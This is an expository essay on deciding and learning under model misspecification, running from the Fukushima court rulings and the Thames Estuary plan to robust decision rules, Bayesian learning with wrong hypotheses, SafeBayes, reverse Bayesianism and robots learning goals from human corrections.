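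In June the Tokyo High Court rejected a claim by TEPCO shareholders against former directors, overturning a 2022 order for four of them to pay the company 13.3 trillion yen. Nuclear Engineering International describes that award as probably the largest for damages ever made in Japan. The 2022 judges had found that the government assessment had "considerable scientific reliability" and that nuclear operators had a duty to prevent an accident even if the possibility was remote, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022).

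Much of the disagreement came from the question each court asked. The prosecutors could not show that TEPCO would have finished a sea wall by March 2011, so the criminal case depended on whether the managers should have shut the plant down. The High Court reached the same question by reasoning that if a tsunami above 10 metres was foreseeable enough to create a legal duty, it could also arrive during the building work, so running the plant in the meantime would have been unacceptable. The evidence therefore had to be strong enough to justify a shutdown to people who cared most about the electricity supply, and the judges found that it was not.

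This reasoning leaves little room for cheaper precautions. The shareholders argued that waterproofing the buildings would have taken about two years and prevented the accident. The court replied that engineers at the time would not have relied on waterproofing alone against water 3 to 5 metres deep. But it also described how another company, Japan Atomic Power, had acted on the same government assessment without fully accepting it. The company built an embankment at its Tokai plant with soil left over from ground works and fitted waterproof doors and shutters, finishing in September 2009. The judges considered the waterproofing inadequate, but the company had done more than commission another study without shutting the plant down.

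Justice Koichi Kusano of the Supreme Court agreed with the acquittals but suggested a different case against the managers. In his view, TEPCO had a duty to tell the regulator promptly about the 15.7-metre result, but it waited until 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. The regulator could have ordered protective work. Reactors had to stop for inspection at least every 13 months and could not restart until they met such an order, so all four might have been shut down when the tsunami struck. Kusano acknowledged that the regulator might not have issued the order.

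It is also uncertain whether defences based on the 2008 result would have worked. Jiji Press' *福島第1原発事故、国の責任否定 津波予見できず* (2021) reports that an earlier Tokyo High Court judgment found they would not have, because the real tsunami differed so much from the calculated one. A wall built only where the calculation showed water rising above the 10-metre ground could have left a gap in front of the reactors. Watertight rooms for the batteries and generators would have depended much less on the wave's direction.

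*Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster*, by the Japanese anti-nuclear group CNIC, argues that both rulings follow a 2022 Supreme Court decision that cleared the government, and that the courts gave too much weight to national energy policy. Lower courts still follow that decision. 张 (2026), in *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*, reports that on 2 September 2026 the Osaka District Court ordered TEPCO to pay some evacuees but found the state not liable, reasoning that regulation would hardly have prevented the accident.

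The High Court wanted a stricter standard for the future. It expected records of past tsunamis to remain too short for reliable prediction, and wrote that directors of nuclear companies must therefore plan for tsunamis differently than they did before 2011.

### What reactor risk assessments leave out

Engineers use a probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the risk of a meltdown. They list the events that could start an accident, estimate how often each happens, and work out the chance that the safety systems then fail. They add up the results to get the core-damage frequency, which is the expected number of fuel-damaging accidents per reactor per year.

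The American nuclear regulator's guidance distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty in this figure. Parameter uncertainty concerns input values, such as how often a pump fails to start. Model uncertainty concerns how to represent a process, such as a leak from a damaged pipe. Completeness uncertainty concerns what the assessment leaves out. Analysts omit some things deliberately, because they lack a method or have limited the scope of the study, and others because nobody has thought of them.

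In Japan, tsunamis were deliberately left out of risk assessments. According to the High Court, methods for assessing tsunami risk were not ready for practical use before 2011. A full assessment would have multiplied the yearly chance of a tsunami of each height by the chance that it would disable the equipment and the chance that this would lead to core damage. At Fukushima, the last two chances were high for any wave well above ground level because the plant had no protection against one. Suppose an assessment that omits tsunamis gives a core-damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year. If destructive tsunamis come once in 10,000 years and always damage the core, the true frequency is 11 in 100,000 a year.

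Organisational failures are harder to include because analysts have failure records for pumps, but not for meetings where nobody asks about a 14-metre wave. In the month after the tsunami, Epstein (2011), in *A Probabilistic Risk Assessment Practioner looks at the Great East Japan Earthquake*, described the accident as a sequence of "equipment, planning, and institutional failures".

One way to look for omissions is to compare predictions with history. Assessments of reactors built in the 1970s and 1980s typically gave a core-damage frequency between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). By March 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. The observed rate depends on what counts as an accident.

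| What counts | Number | Reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima), to 2011 | 3 | 14,500 | 1 in 4,800 |
| Reactors that melted down in those accidents | 5 | 14,500 | 1 in 2,900 |
| Also counting partial melting in early and experimental power reactors | about 12 | 14,500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Major accidents, to 2026 | 3 | about 21,000 | 1 in 7,000 |

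Counting reactors treats the three meltdowns at Fukushima as separate evidence, although one wave caused them all. The broadest count includes reactors very different from those the assessments describe. The Chernobyl reactor also had a very different design, and no comparable assessment. A count that stops just after an accident makes the rate look too high.

The narrowest count is compatible with the upper end of the predictions. The chance of three or more major accidents by 2011 was about 18 per cent if the risk was 1 in 10,000, and about 1 in 2,000 if it was 1 in 100,000. The accident record is therefore good evidence that the average risk was well above the most optimistic estimates, but we cannot tell from it how much of the gap came from omitted causes.

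### How the Thames plan works

The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river in east London, has protected the city from North Sea storm surges since 1982. Its designers allowed for sea-level rise until about 2030. In 2012 the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published the Thames Estuary 2100 plan for the rest of the century. The defences protect about 1.4 million people.

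The planners faced deep uncertainty, in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, how their actions lead to outcomes, how probable those outcomes are or how to value them. Nobody could give a reliable probability for the height of the sea in 2100, because it depends on future emissions and on how ice sheets respond to warming. Extreme value theory could not supply one either, because it extrapolates from past extremes and the mean sea level is changing.

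The planners first asked how high the water could rise before each wall or gate stopped giving adequate protection, rather than starting from a forecast. This threshold depends on the structure and is the same whether the sea reaches it in 2060 or 2120.

They then listed the options for going further and the rise in water level that each could handle. The agency could raise the walls and modify the existing barrier, set aside land to flood during a surge, build a new barrier downstream, or close the river with a permanent barrage and ship locks. Some options can follow others, so the planners arranged them into pathways. For example, the agency could raise the walls first and still build a new barrier later.

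The next step was to work backwards from each threshold to the date of the decision. The water keeps rising while engineers design and build, so

trigger level = threshold − (rate of rise × lead time).

Suppose the barrier needs replacing once the sea is 60 centimetres higher than today, and the work takes 30 years. If the sea rises 8 millimetres a year, it will rise 24 centimetres during the work, so the agency must decide by the time the sea has risen 36 centimetres, in 45 years. At 15 millimetres a year, the sea will rise 45 centimetres during the work, so the agency must decide by 15 centimetres, in ten years. The agency therefore has to monitor the rate of rise as well as the level.

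The plan set ten indicators to monitor, including sea level, surge heights, the condition of the defences and the number of times the barrier closes. Too many closures leave too little time for maintenance, and the agency considers about 50 a year the limit. The barrier closed 50 times in the winter of 2013–14, nine times for tides and surges and 41 times to relieve flooding from heavy rain upstream. One bad winter is a poor reason to build a new barrier, so the agency reviews the indicators over several years before it changes the plan.

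### The extreme sea-level scenario

The timetable in the 2012 plan assumed that the sea level would rise by about 90 centimetres by 2100. The planners also used an extreme scenario called H++, for which climate scientists did not estimate a probability. In an early version, the highest surge levels rose by 4.2 metres. After further research, the scientists found that a large increase in storm surges was unlikely and lowered the figure to 2.7 metres, of which up to 1.9 metres came from the rise in mean sea level.

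The agency did not build for the 2.7-metre scenario but used it to check that some pathway could still protect London if the sea rose that far, and that early work would not block that pathway. The planners could, for example, keep land free for larger walls or a new barrier at little cost. If no option had worked at 2.7 metres, they would have learned this decades in advance.

TEPCO could have treated its 15.7-metre figure in a similar way. Its staff mainly discussed whether to adopt the figure as a new design height, which meant building a huge wall, or to leave it out until the experts agreed. If they had treated it as an extreme scenario, they would have asked which equipment was sure to fail at that height and what could be moved or sealed cheaply.

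The agency updated the plan in 2023 after its first ten-year review, which found that sea-level rise was speeding up. It brought forward the deadline for raising the walls upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. Higher walls let the agency close the barrier less often. The agency must now decide by 2040, instead of 2050, how to upgrade or replace the barrier, so that the new arrangement is ready by 2070.

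This approach suits a hazard that grows slowly and visibly. Monitoring sea level would not have helped at Fukushima, because a tsunami gives no such gradual warning. A nuclear company could instead use new findings as triggers. For example, it could agree in advance to waterproof a plant within two years of a government report that a 10-metre wave is possible, though it would still have to keep that agreement when the report arrived.

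### Choosing without agreed probabilities

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed robust decision making in the early 2000s as a way to compare plans under deep uncertainty. The analyst tests each plan against many possible futures, looks for the conditions in which it fails, and changes the plan to cope with them. The aim is a plan that performs acceptably over a wide range of futures, even if another would be better in the most likely one.

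A related rule is minimax regret. A plan's regret in a given future is its cost minus the cost of the best plan for that future. The rule selects the plan whose largest regret across the possible futures is smallest. In the invented example below, the costs include flood damage.

| Plan | Cost if the sea rises slowly | Cost if it rises fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the walls only | 2 | 42 | 32 |
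| Build a new barrier now | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Raise the walls, reserve a site and build the barrier only if needed | 3 | 12 | 2 |

If the sea rises slowly, the walls alone are the cheapest plan, and building the barrier now costs 8 more. If it rises fast, building the barrier now is cheapest, and relying on the walls costs 32 more. The flexible plan is never the cheapest, but it costs at most 2 more than the cheapest plan. A planner who looked only at the highest possible cost would build the barrier now, because its highest cost is 10, compared with 12 for the flexible plan.

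The flexible plan also has the lowest expected cost whenever the chance of a fast rise is between about 3 and 78 per cent, so people whose estimates of that chance differ by a factor of 20 can still agree on the plan. But the result depends on which futures are listed. Adding an outlandish future with enormous damage can change which plan has the smallest regret, and the comparison doesn't count how well a plan would cope with a future that nobody listed.

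### A rule for people who distrust their models

Minimax regret does not use probabilities, even where a model supplies reasonable ones. In *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, the economists Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2021) propose a rule for people who have models but believe all of them are approximations. They call models with a scientific motivation structured models, and the set of these, Q, is the hypothesis space. All other distributions are unstructured. They have no theory behind them and are used only to test how much worse the choice would turn out if the structured models were wrong.

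The value of an action a is

V(a) = min over p of { E_p[u(a)] + λ × min over q in Q of R(p‖q) }.

Here E_p[u(a)] is the expected utility of the action if the true distribution is p, and R is the relative entropy, a measure of how far p is from a structured model q:

R(p‖q) = Σ p(s) ln(p(s)/q(s)),

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes s.

One can imagine an opponent who picks the distribution p to make the action look as bad as possible, but who incurs a penalty for moving away from the nearest structured model. The multiplier λ scales this penalty. A low λ penalizes large departures only lightly, so it represents a strong fear of misspecification. As λ grows without limit, the opponent can choose only structured models, and the rule reduces to picking the action whose worst expected utility across those models is highest. With a single structured model, the rule becomes ordinary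 expected utility maximization.

Suppose a town's only model puts the probability of a flood at 1 per cent. The flood would cost 100, and a defence that prevents it costs 3. The expected loss without the defence is 1, so a town that trusts the model will not build it.

For a town that does not, Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues give a formula that avoids searching through every possible p. Written for losses instead of utilities, the penalised loss with one model is

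λ ln E_q[exp(loss/λ)].

The defence costs 3 for certain, so its penalised loss is 3 at every λ. Without the defence, the penalised loss at λ = 100 is

100 × ln(0.99 + 0.01 × e¹) ≈ 1.7,

which is less than 3, so the town still does not build. At λ = 20 it is

20 × ln(0.99 + 0.01 × e⁵) ≈ 18,

and the town builds. The two options are equal at a λ of about 51.

The opponent's choice of p shows how much pessimism each value of λ implies. At λ = 100, the worst distribution gives the flood a probability of 2.7 per cent. At λ = 20, it gives 60 per cent, and the expected loss is 60. The town then acts on a loss of 18, because the rule subtracts a penalty for how far this distribution lies from the model.

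With several structured models, the rule evaluates each action using the model that makes it look worst. If λ stays fixed, adding a model can only lower an action's value or leave it unchanged. But even a decision-maker who fears misspecification, if they follow this rule, will never prefer to bet on one event over another that all the models rate as at least as likely.

### Events that every model rules out

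Suppose the town's only model gives the flood a probability of zero. Any distribution p that gives the flood a positive probability then has infinite relative entropy, because the formula divides by zero, so the opponent never chooses it. The penalised loss is therefore zero for every λ, and even a very fearful town does not build the defence.

A tiny positive probability can change the result. If the model gives the flood a one-in-a-million chance, the penalised loss at λ = 5 is about 31, and the town builds.

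Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues assume as an axiom that the decision-maker is indifferent between two actions if every structured model gives probability one to their having the same results. The decision rule therefore protects against wrong probabilities for events that at least one model allows, but not against events that all of them exclude.

The 2002 engineering method used at Fukushima excluded tsunami earthquakes in the nearby trench. A planner who used only that model would have given a 10-metre flood zero probability and built nothing, however cautiously they applied the rule. Adding the government's assessment as a second model would have removed the problem, because only one model has to give the flood a positive probability. The list of models therefore matters more than λ. According to the High Court, 17 of the 29 members of the committee behind the engineering method worked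 for power companies or related businesses, but the court found no evidence that this had biased the discussion.

### The cost of caution and the choice of λ

Closing Fukushima Daiichi because of the 2008 result would have been very expensive. The High Court noted that TEPCO would have had to close its other Fukushima plant too, and that the two plants generated about 23 per cent of the electricity its area used. Fuel cost 0.4 to 0.6 yen per kilowatt-hour for nuclear power and 6.9 to 11.2 yen for oil, coal and gas. TEPCO sold about 290 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so replacing 23 per cent of that would have cost roughly 400 to 700 billion yen a year. The 2022 award valued the accident at 13.3 trillion yen. On these figures alone, a shutdown would have been worthwhile only if the yearly chance of an accident was above about 3 to 5 per cent, hundreds of times the estimates from TEPCO's tsunami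 analyses.

This is a strong argument against an immediate shutdown, even allowing for non-monetary harm, but a much weaker one against small precautions. At a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is about 1.3 billion yen a year, or 40 billion over 30 years. Sealing doors and moving some batteries uphill could well have cost less. A decision-maker who fears that the model is misspecified would value such measures even more, so the cost of caution is a reason to look for cheap options before debating expensive ones.

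The other main objection is that λ is arbitrary. In the example, the town builds if λ is 50 but not if it is 52, and the axioms don't determine which value to use. An official could therefore choose a project first and then pick a λ that justifies it. Because λ has the same units as the loss, a value that is cautious for a garden wall may also be reckless for a power station.

One reply is to report the break-even value of λ instead of choosing a value. At the break-even value of 51, the flood has a probability of 6.7 per cent under the worst distribution. The town can then discuss whether its model could plausibly be that wrong, which is easier than discussing λ itself.

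In earlier work, Hansen and the economist Thomas Sargent proposed another answer, which is to consider only distributions that the available data could not easily distinguish from the model. Suppose the town's 1 per cent is a yearly chance and there has been no flood for 50 years. The probability of 50 years without a flood is 61 per cent under the model, 26 per cent if the true yearly chance is 2.7 per cent, 3 per cent if it is 6.7 per cent, and about 1 in 10²⁰ if it is 60 per cent. The record therefore rules out the 60 per cent chance that corresponds to λ = 20, and casts doubt on the 6.7 per cent that the town would need to justify building.

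The same test gives little guidance about the rarest disasters, because a short record with no disasters is likely even if the true chance is ten times the model's estimate. TEPCO's two tsunami analyses differed by about a factor of ten, and the plant had been running for only 40 years.

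## A regression experiment: Bayesian learning when the truth is not among the hypotheses

Planners who fear that all their models are wrong can choose cautiously, for example with the rule of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues. More data may not expose a bad set of models, though planners will keep collecting it in that hope. Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses a learner starts with, so if the truth is not among them, more data can make the learner almost certain of something false.

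### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

Suppose a coin is fair, but a learner considers only two possibilities, that the chance of heads is 0.3 or that it is 0.6, and starts by giving them equal probability. Each head doubles the odds in favour of 0.6, because 0.6/0.3 = 2. Each tail multiplies them by 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. A fair coin lands heads half the time, so the average toss adds

½ ln(0.6/0.3) + ½ ln(0.4/0.7) ≈ 0.067 nats

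to the logarithm of the odds. After 200 tosses with 100 heads, the total is 13.4 nats, and the learner gives odds of about 630,000 to 1 in favour of a false hypothesis.

In about 7 per cent of runs, the coin gives fewer than 90 heads and the learner favours 0.3 over 0.6. After 2,000 tosses, the chance that it favours 0.3 is about one in a million, and the typical odds in favour of 0.6 are 10⁵⁸ to 1.

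Bayesian learning favors the 0.6 hypothesis because it is closer to the truth in relative entropy, the measure of distance between distributions that the rule for cautious planners uses. The fair coin is 0.020 nats from the 0.6 hypothesis and 0.087 nats from the 0.3 hypothesis, and the difference is the 0.067 nats per toss.

Berk proved a general version of this in 1966. Under certain conditions, a learner who uses Bayes' rule ends up with almost all probability on the hypotheses closest to the truth in relative entropy. Halbert White showed in 1982 that maximum likelihood, which picks the best-fitting hypothesis, also converges on the hypotheses closest to the truth in this sense. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, notes that a poor choice of starting probabilities matters less as data accumulate, but more data generally do not reduce the effect of a wrong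 set of hypotheses.

The closest hypothesis may also be a poor one for its intended use. Relative entropy is based on the logarithmic score, so a single outlier with very low probability under one hypothesis can change which hypothesis fits best. Jewson describes methods that replace this score with a loss that limits the effect of outliers. These methods suit an analyst who wants a typical value and suspects that the outliers are mistakes. An engineer designing a flood wall should be wary of these methods, because the outliers may be the only data about the tail.

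### The regression experiment

Berk's result needs conditions that can fail in quite ordinary problems, as Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found in a series of simulations. They used linear regression, which predicts a quantity Y from a number of inputs:

Y = β₀ + β₁X₁ + … + βₚXₚ + noise.

The prior covered 51 models, which used between 0 and 50 of the inputs, and gave more probability to the simpler ones. A uniform prior made no visible difference. All the models assumed normally distributed noise whose variance, σ², did not depend on the inputs.

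The simulated data broke this assumption. For each data point, the program tossed a coin. On tails, it drew the inputs at random and set Y to 0.1 × (X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄) plus noise with a variance of 1/20. On heads, it set Y and all the inputs to zero. About half of the points therefore had no noise, and Grünwald and van Ommen call these the easy points.

No model on the list describes such data exactly, but the one with four inputs, the right coefficients and σ² = 1/40 comes very close. It predicts Y as well as any model can, and its σ² equals its average squared error, because half the points have a noise variance of 1/20 and the other half have none. In a control experiment, every point had noise with a variance of 1/40, so this model was exactly true.

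In the control experiment, ordinary Bayesian learning soon found the right model and predicted well. With the easy points, it gave most of its probability to models with many useless inputs and predicted badly. It also underestimated the size of its errors. It eventually recovered, but needed far more data than in the control. Allowing up to 100 inputs instead of 50 delayed the recovery further, though it did no harm in the control.

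In a version of the experiment with curves, the true relationship was a flat line at zero, and the learner could fit polynomials of degree up to 50. After 100 points, about half of them easy ones lying exactly on the true line, the learner's curve wiggled well away from that line. When Grünwald and van Ommen removed the easy points, the same method did well with the remaining half of the data, so the easy points had caused the failure.

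### Why accurate points made the predictions worse

Bayes' rule scores a model by the probability it gave to all the data, averaged over its possible coefficients. When the learner also estimates the noise variance, halving the sum of squared errors adds about (n/2) ln 2 to the log of that probability, where n is the number of points. With 50 noisy points, the gain is about 17 nats. Adding 50 easy points raises n to 100 and doubles the gain to about 35 nats.

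Extra inputs also carry a penalty, because a model with many coefficients spreads its probability over many possible curves. The penalty depends on how precisely the data determine the coefficients. The easy points add almost nothing to the penalty because all their inputs are zero, so they increase the net benefit of using useless inputs to fit the noise in the other points.

Grünwald and van Ommen explain the failure through the learner's overall forecast, which averages over all the hypotheses that still have some probability. The curves nearly agree where the inputs are zero, so the forecast is precise there and vague elsewhere, where they disagree. The real noise is also smaller where the inputs are zero, so the average can be closer to the truth than any single hypothesis, even though the individual curves are bad.

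They call this hypercompression, because a forecaster with a better logarithmic score could also compress the data into fewer bits. Hypercompression explains how the learner could get a good logarithmic score and still predict Y badly. The very precise forecasts at the easy points made up for poor ones elsewhere, so Bayes' rule did little to move the learner to the best single model.

### Repairing the experiment with a learning rate

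The repair is to make the learner respond less strongly to data. The statistician raises the likelihood, the probability that a hypothesis θ gives to the data, to a power η (eta), called the learning rate:

new probability of θ ∝ old probability of θ × (likelihood of the data under θ)^η.

Ordinary Bayesian learning uses η = 1, and a learner with η = 0 never updates its prior. With η = ½, 100 points count as 50, so halving the squared error in the example is again worth 17 nats. This removes the extra reward that the easy points created.

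In practice nobody knows the right η in advance. Grünwald's method, SafeBayes, tries a range of values from 1 down to 1/256. For each value, it goes through the data in order and predicts each point from the earlier ones. An ordinary Bayesian would score the averaged forecast, −ln E[f(y|θ)], where f(y|θ) is the probability density that hypothesis θ gave to the observed y and E averages over the current probabilities. SafeBayes scores the hypotheses one at a time and then averages their scores:

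E[−ln f(y|θ)].

SafeBayes keeps the learning rate η with the lowest total. Bad hypotheses can no longer score well by cancelling out one another's errors, so the total is low only when most of the probability is on good hypotheses. In the example with curves, SafeBayes chose an η of about 0.4.

With this method, the learner did nearly as well as ordinary Bayes in the control experiment and far better than ordinary Bayes when half the points were easy. In that second case, it needed about twice as many points as in the control to reach the same accuracy, which is reasonable because the easy points carry little information. Ordinary Bayesian methods for choosing η failed because they tended to pick values close to 1. Several standard model selection methods, including most forms of cross-validation, also had severe problems with these data.

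Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose an experiment that would be difficult for Bayesian learning. The effect shrinks if the easy points have a little noise, and with one commonly recommended choice of starting probabilities, it appeared only when more than half the points were easy. But Rianne de Heide found the same pattern in real data, including daily maximum temperatures at Seattle airport and air pollution measurements from London.

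A lower learning rate can also correct overconfidence. Suppose an analyst estimates an average from measurements whose variance is 4 but assumes that it is 1. The analyst's 95 per cent interval will contain the true average only 67 per cent of the time. Setting η to ¼ widens the interval by the right amount. Jewson points out that a model with several unknown quantities may need a different correction for each, which a single learning rate generally cannot provide.

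A learning rate also cannot add a missing hypothesis. With η = ½, the coin learner's odds after 200 tosses are about 800 to 1 instead of 630,000 to 1, but they still favour 0.6, so the learner makes the same mistake more slowly. In the regression experiment, by contrast, a nearly perfect model was on the list and the learner only had to find it. Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge in the paper's supplementary material that SafeBayes cannot handle some other kinds of misspecification.

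### Checking whether any hypothesis fits

The coin learner could have detected the problem by checking how well 0.6 fits the data, instead of how much better it fits than 0.3. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi argued in 2013 that such checks are an essential part of Bayesian statistics, because the true model is hardly ever among the hypotheses. They recommend posterior predictive checks, in which the analyst repeatedly draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and uses it to simulate a new data set. If the real data look unlike nearly all the simulated sets, something is wrong with the whole set of hypotheses.

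After 200 tosses, the coin learner puts almost all its probability on 0.6, so the simulated sets contain about 120 heads on average. Only about 0.3 per cent of them contain 100 heads or fewer. The learner favours 0.6 by 630,000 to 1, even though the actual result would be very unusual if 0.6 were correct.

The analyst has to choose what to compare. In the regression experiment, the best model on the list would pass a check on the average size of the errors, because σ² = 1/40 is correct on average. Counting the points where Y is exactly zero would expose the problem, since simulated noise practically never gives exactly zero. Hypercompression is another sign. After about 90 points, the learner's averaged forecast was more than 30 nats ahead of the best single hypothesis. If the models and starting probabilities were right, a lead that large would have a probability below 1 in 10 trillion.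 In real problems, however, the analyst doesn't know which hypothesis is best and so cannot measure this lead directly.

Posterior predictive checks also test the model on the same data used to fit it, which makes them lenient. They can only detect a problem that has affected the data, so they would not reveal that the town's flood model is missing the dam.

### Learners that influence their own data

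The learner's beliefs don't affect how the coin lands, but a shop's beliefs affect the data it gets, because it chooses its prices and sees only how many people buy at those prices. Many online systems handle such problems with Thompson sampling. Before each action, the program draws one hypothesis at random according to its current probability, then takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true. It therefore tries less promising actions now and then, and learns from the results.

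*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, 2025) studies a program whose hypotheses do not include the truth. The program quickly discards hypotheses that fit worse than others whichever action it takes, but it may never settle on one of the rest. Its total loss compared with the best action can grow in proportion to time, rather than with the logarithm of time as it does when the truth is among the hypotheses.

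In a revised version of the paper, Dai, Chen and Qian (2026) worked out all the possible outcomes for two actions and two hypotheses. In one of their examples, a firm learns about demand while setting prices. Suppose a shop believes that it loses one sale for each extra pound it charges, but does not know the overall level of demand. Under its high hypothesis, sales are 12 minus the price, so the best price is £6. Under its low hypothesis, sales are 8 minus the price, so the best price is £4. The table adds two possible truths, one in which customers are more sensitive to price than the shop believes and one in which they are less sensitive.

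| Price | Sales under high hypothesis | Sales under low hypothesis | True sales, sensitive customers | True sales, insensitive customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £4 | 8 | 4 | 7 | 5.5 |
| £6 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |

With sensitive customers, charging £6 brings in 3 sales. This is closer to what the low hypothesis predicts, so the shop moves towards £4. There it makes 7 sales, which is closer to what the high hypothesis predicts, so it moves back towards £6. Each price produces evidence against the hypothesis that led the shop to choose it, so the shop never stops switching. In the long run it charges each price half the time and earns an average of £5 less per period than if it always charged £4.

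With insensitive customers, each price produces evidence for the hypothesis that recommended it. The shop eventually settles on one price, and which one depends on early luck. If it settles on £4, it earns £22 per period instead of £27, and updating by Bayes' rule makes the shop ever more certain that it is right. A predictive check could reveal the mistake, because the low hypothesis predicts 4 sales at that price and the shop makes 5.5.

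One hypothesis may also fit better at both prices, and then the program settles on it. Dai and colleagues expect endless switching among all the hypotheses to become rarer as the list gets longer, because the conditions for it become stricter.

Thompson sampling can also fail because of its starting probabilities. According to *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025), a program that initially underestimates the best action's chance of being best may try it too rarely to correct the mistake. The average loss per period from using an imperfect model won't necessarily shrink, however long the program runs.

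### Why a catch-all hypothesis is not enough

One remedy is to add "something else" to the list of hypotheses, but people tend to give such a catch-all too little probability, as the experiment with car mechanics showed. Bayes' rule also needs a likelihood for every hypothesis, and "something else" doesn't give each sequence of tosses a definite probability the way "the chance of heads is 0.6" does.

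The coin learner could define "something else" as a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Under this hypothesis, the probability of 100 heads in 200 tosses is 1 in 201, about five times as high as it is for a coin with a 0.6 chance of heads, so the evidence favours the catch-all. But if the learner defines "something else" as a coin with two heads, the first tail rules it out. Either definition replaces the catch-all with a particular hypothesis, which may also exclude the truth.

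The philosophers Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) proposed keeping a catch-all hypothesis, which says that none of the listed theories is true, but leaving its likelihood unspecified. The learner can then compare the listed theories with one another but cannot calculate the probability of any of them. The economists Karni and Vierø (2016) model a decision-maker who assigns a probability to discovering an outcome they cannot yet imagine, and a value to that outcome. Such a person can hold something in reserve for surprises but still cannot tell from data whether one is likely.

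### Adding a new hypothesis to the list

Sooner or later somebody may think of the missing hypothesis. Bayes' rule offers no way to add it, since a hypothesis that was not on the list had no probability to update. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule for this case. The new hypothesis takes probability from all the old ones in proportion, so that for any two old hypotheses A and B,

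new P(A) / new P(B) = old P(A) / old P(B).

They call it reverse Bayesianism because it adds possibilities, whereas ordinary Bayesian learning rules them out. In one of their examples, doctors during the French attempt to build the Panama Canal stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the water. The doctors knew about the bowls and the fever, but it had not occurred to them that the bowls could help spread the fever.

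The rule works well for the coin. Suppose the learner realises after 200 tosses, 100 of them heads, that the coin might be fair, and decides that this hypothesis should have started with a probability of 10 per cent. The tosses favour a fair coin over the 0.6 hypothesis by about 59 to 1, so the probability that the coin is fair should now be about 93 per cent. The odds between the two old hypotheses are still 630,000 to 1, as the rule requires.

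The rule did not supply the 10 per cent, however. In *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) note that reverse Bayesianism does not fully determine the new probabilities, and they propose an extra assumption to narrow them down. If the learner had given the fair coin 10 per cent now, without going back to the tosses, the ratio between the old hypotheses would have been just as good, but the answer would have been far worse.

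Steele and Stefánsson object in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that a new idea can be evidence about old ones. Suppose your partner tells you that they have to work late, but you see them enter your best friend's house. You conclude that they are having an affair rather than just being friends. Another friend then suggests that the two may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had not occurred to you. You now reasonably think an affair is less likely relative to friendship, so the ratio between the probabilities of two old hypotheses has changed. The paper gives a similar example from physics, where the theory of relativity changed scientists' relative confidence in older claims about the speed of light.

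A defender could say that in such cases you first become aware of the party, which doesn't change the old ratios, and then learn something from it in the usual way. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) formally separates these two steps, though it accepts that becoming aware of something can also be informative. Steele and Stefánsson find the split artificial, because nothing that could count as new evidence happens between the two steps. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, makes a different split, in which a person must first work out how the new possibility changes the list and only then decide how to spread probability over the new list.

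Others have loosened the rule. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a discovery to rule out some of the old possibilities. Schipper (2025) considers people who are slightly unsure of their starting probabilities, and shows that a new idea may lead them to replace those probabilities. A looser rule seems right for the town with the dam, because an analyst who realises that the model left out dam failure also has reason to doubt that the rest of the list was drawn up carefully.

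### A learning theory for unlisted truths

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, is a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses do not describe the world completely. In its basic form, each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the action with the best worst-case result across the set. For example, one hypothesis might be that the chance of heads is between 0.3 and 0.6 on every toss and may change from toss to toss. This set includes the fair coin, although nobody listed it. An agent who accepts the hypothesis would pay up to 30 pence for a ticket that pays £1 on heads, and up to 40 pence for one that pays £1 on tails. It will not lose money on average at these prices, but if the coin is fair, it will turn down a 45 pence ticket that is worth 50 pence on average. Kosoy and Appel have since proved limits on how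 much such agents can lose while they learn, in some classes of problem. The guarantees still require at least one of the sets to contain the truth. This is easier than listing the truth exactly, but a set wide enough to contain almost anything gives the agent very little help in choosing an action.

### Robots that learn goals from corrections

The same problem arises when robots learn goals from people. Engineers usually give the robot a list of features that people might care about, such as a cup's height above a table, and the robot estimates from a person's behaviour how much each feature matters. Suppose a robot arm is carrying coffee over a desk, and its owner pushes it away from a laptop. If the list does not include distance from the laptop, the robot will attribute the push to a feature that is on the list, and may conclude that its owner wants it to keep away from people.

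Andreea Bobu, Andrea Bajcsy and colleagues developed a way to avoid this in papers from 2018 and 2020. They started from a standard model of human behaviour, in which the probability of a push depends on how costly it would be for a person with a given goal:

P(push | goal) ∝ exp(−β × cost of the push under that goal).

Here β is a measure of fit, not a regression coefficient. A high β means that people nearly always choose the best push for their goal, and β = 0 means that they push at random. Earlier methods fixed β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues had the robot estimate it. If no goal on the list explains a push well, the best estimate of β is low, and the robot hardly changes its goals.

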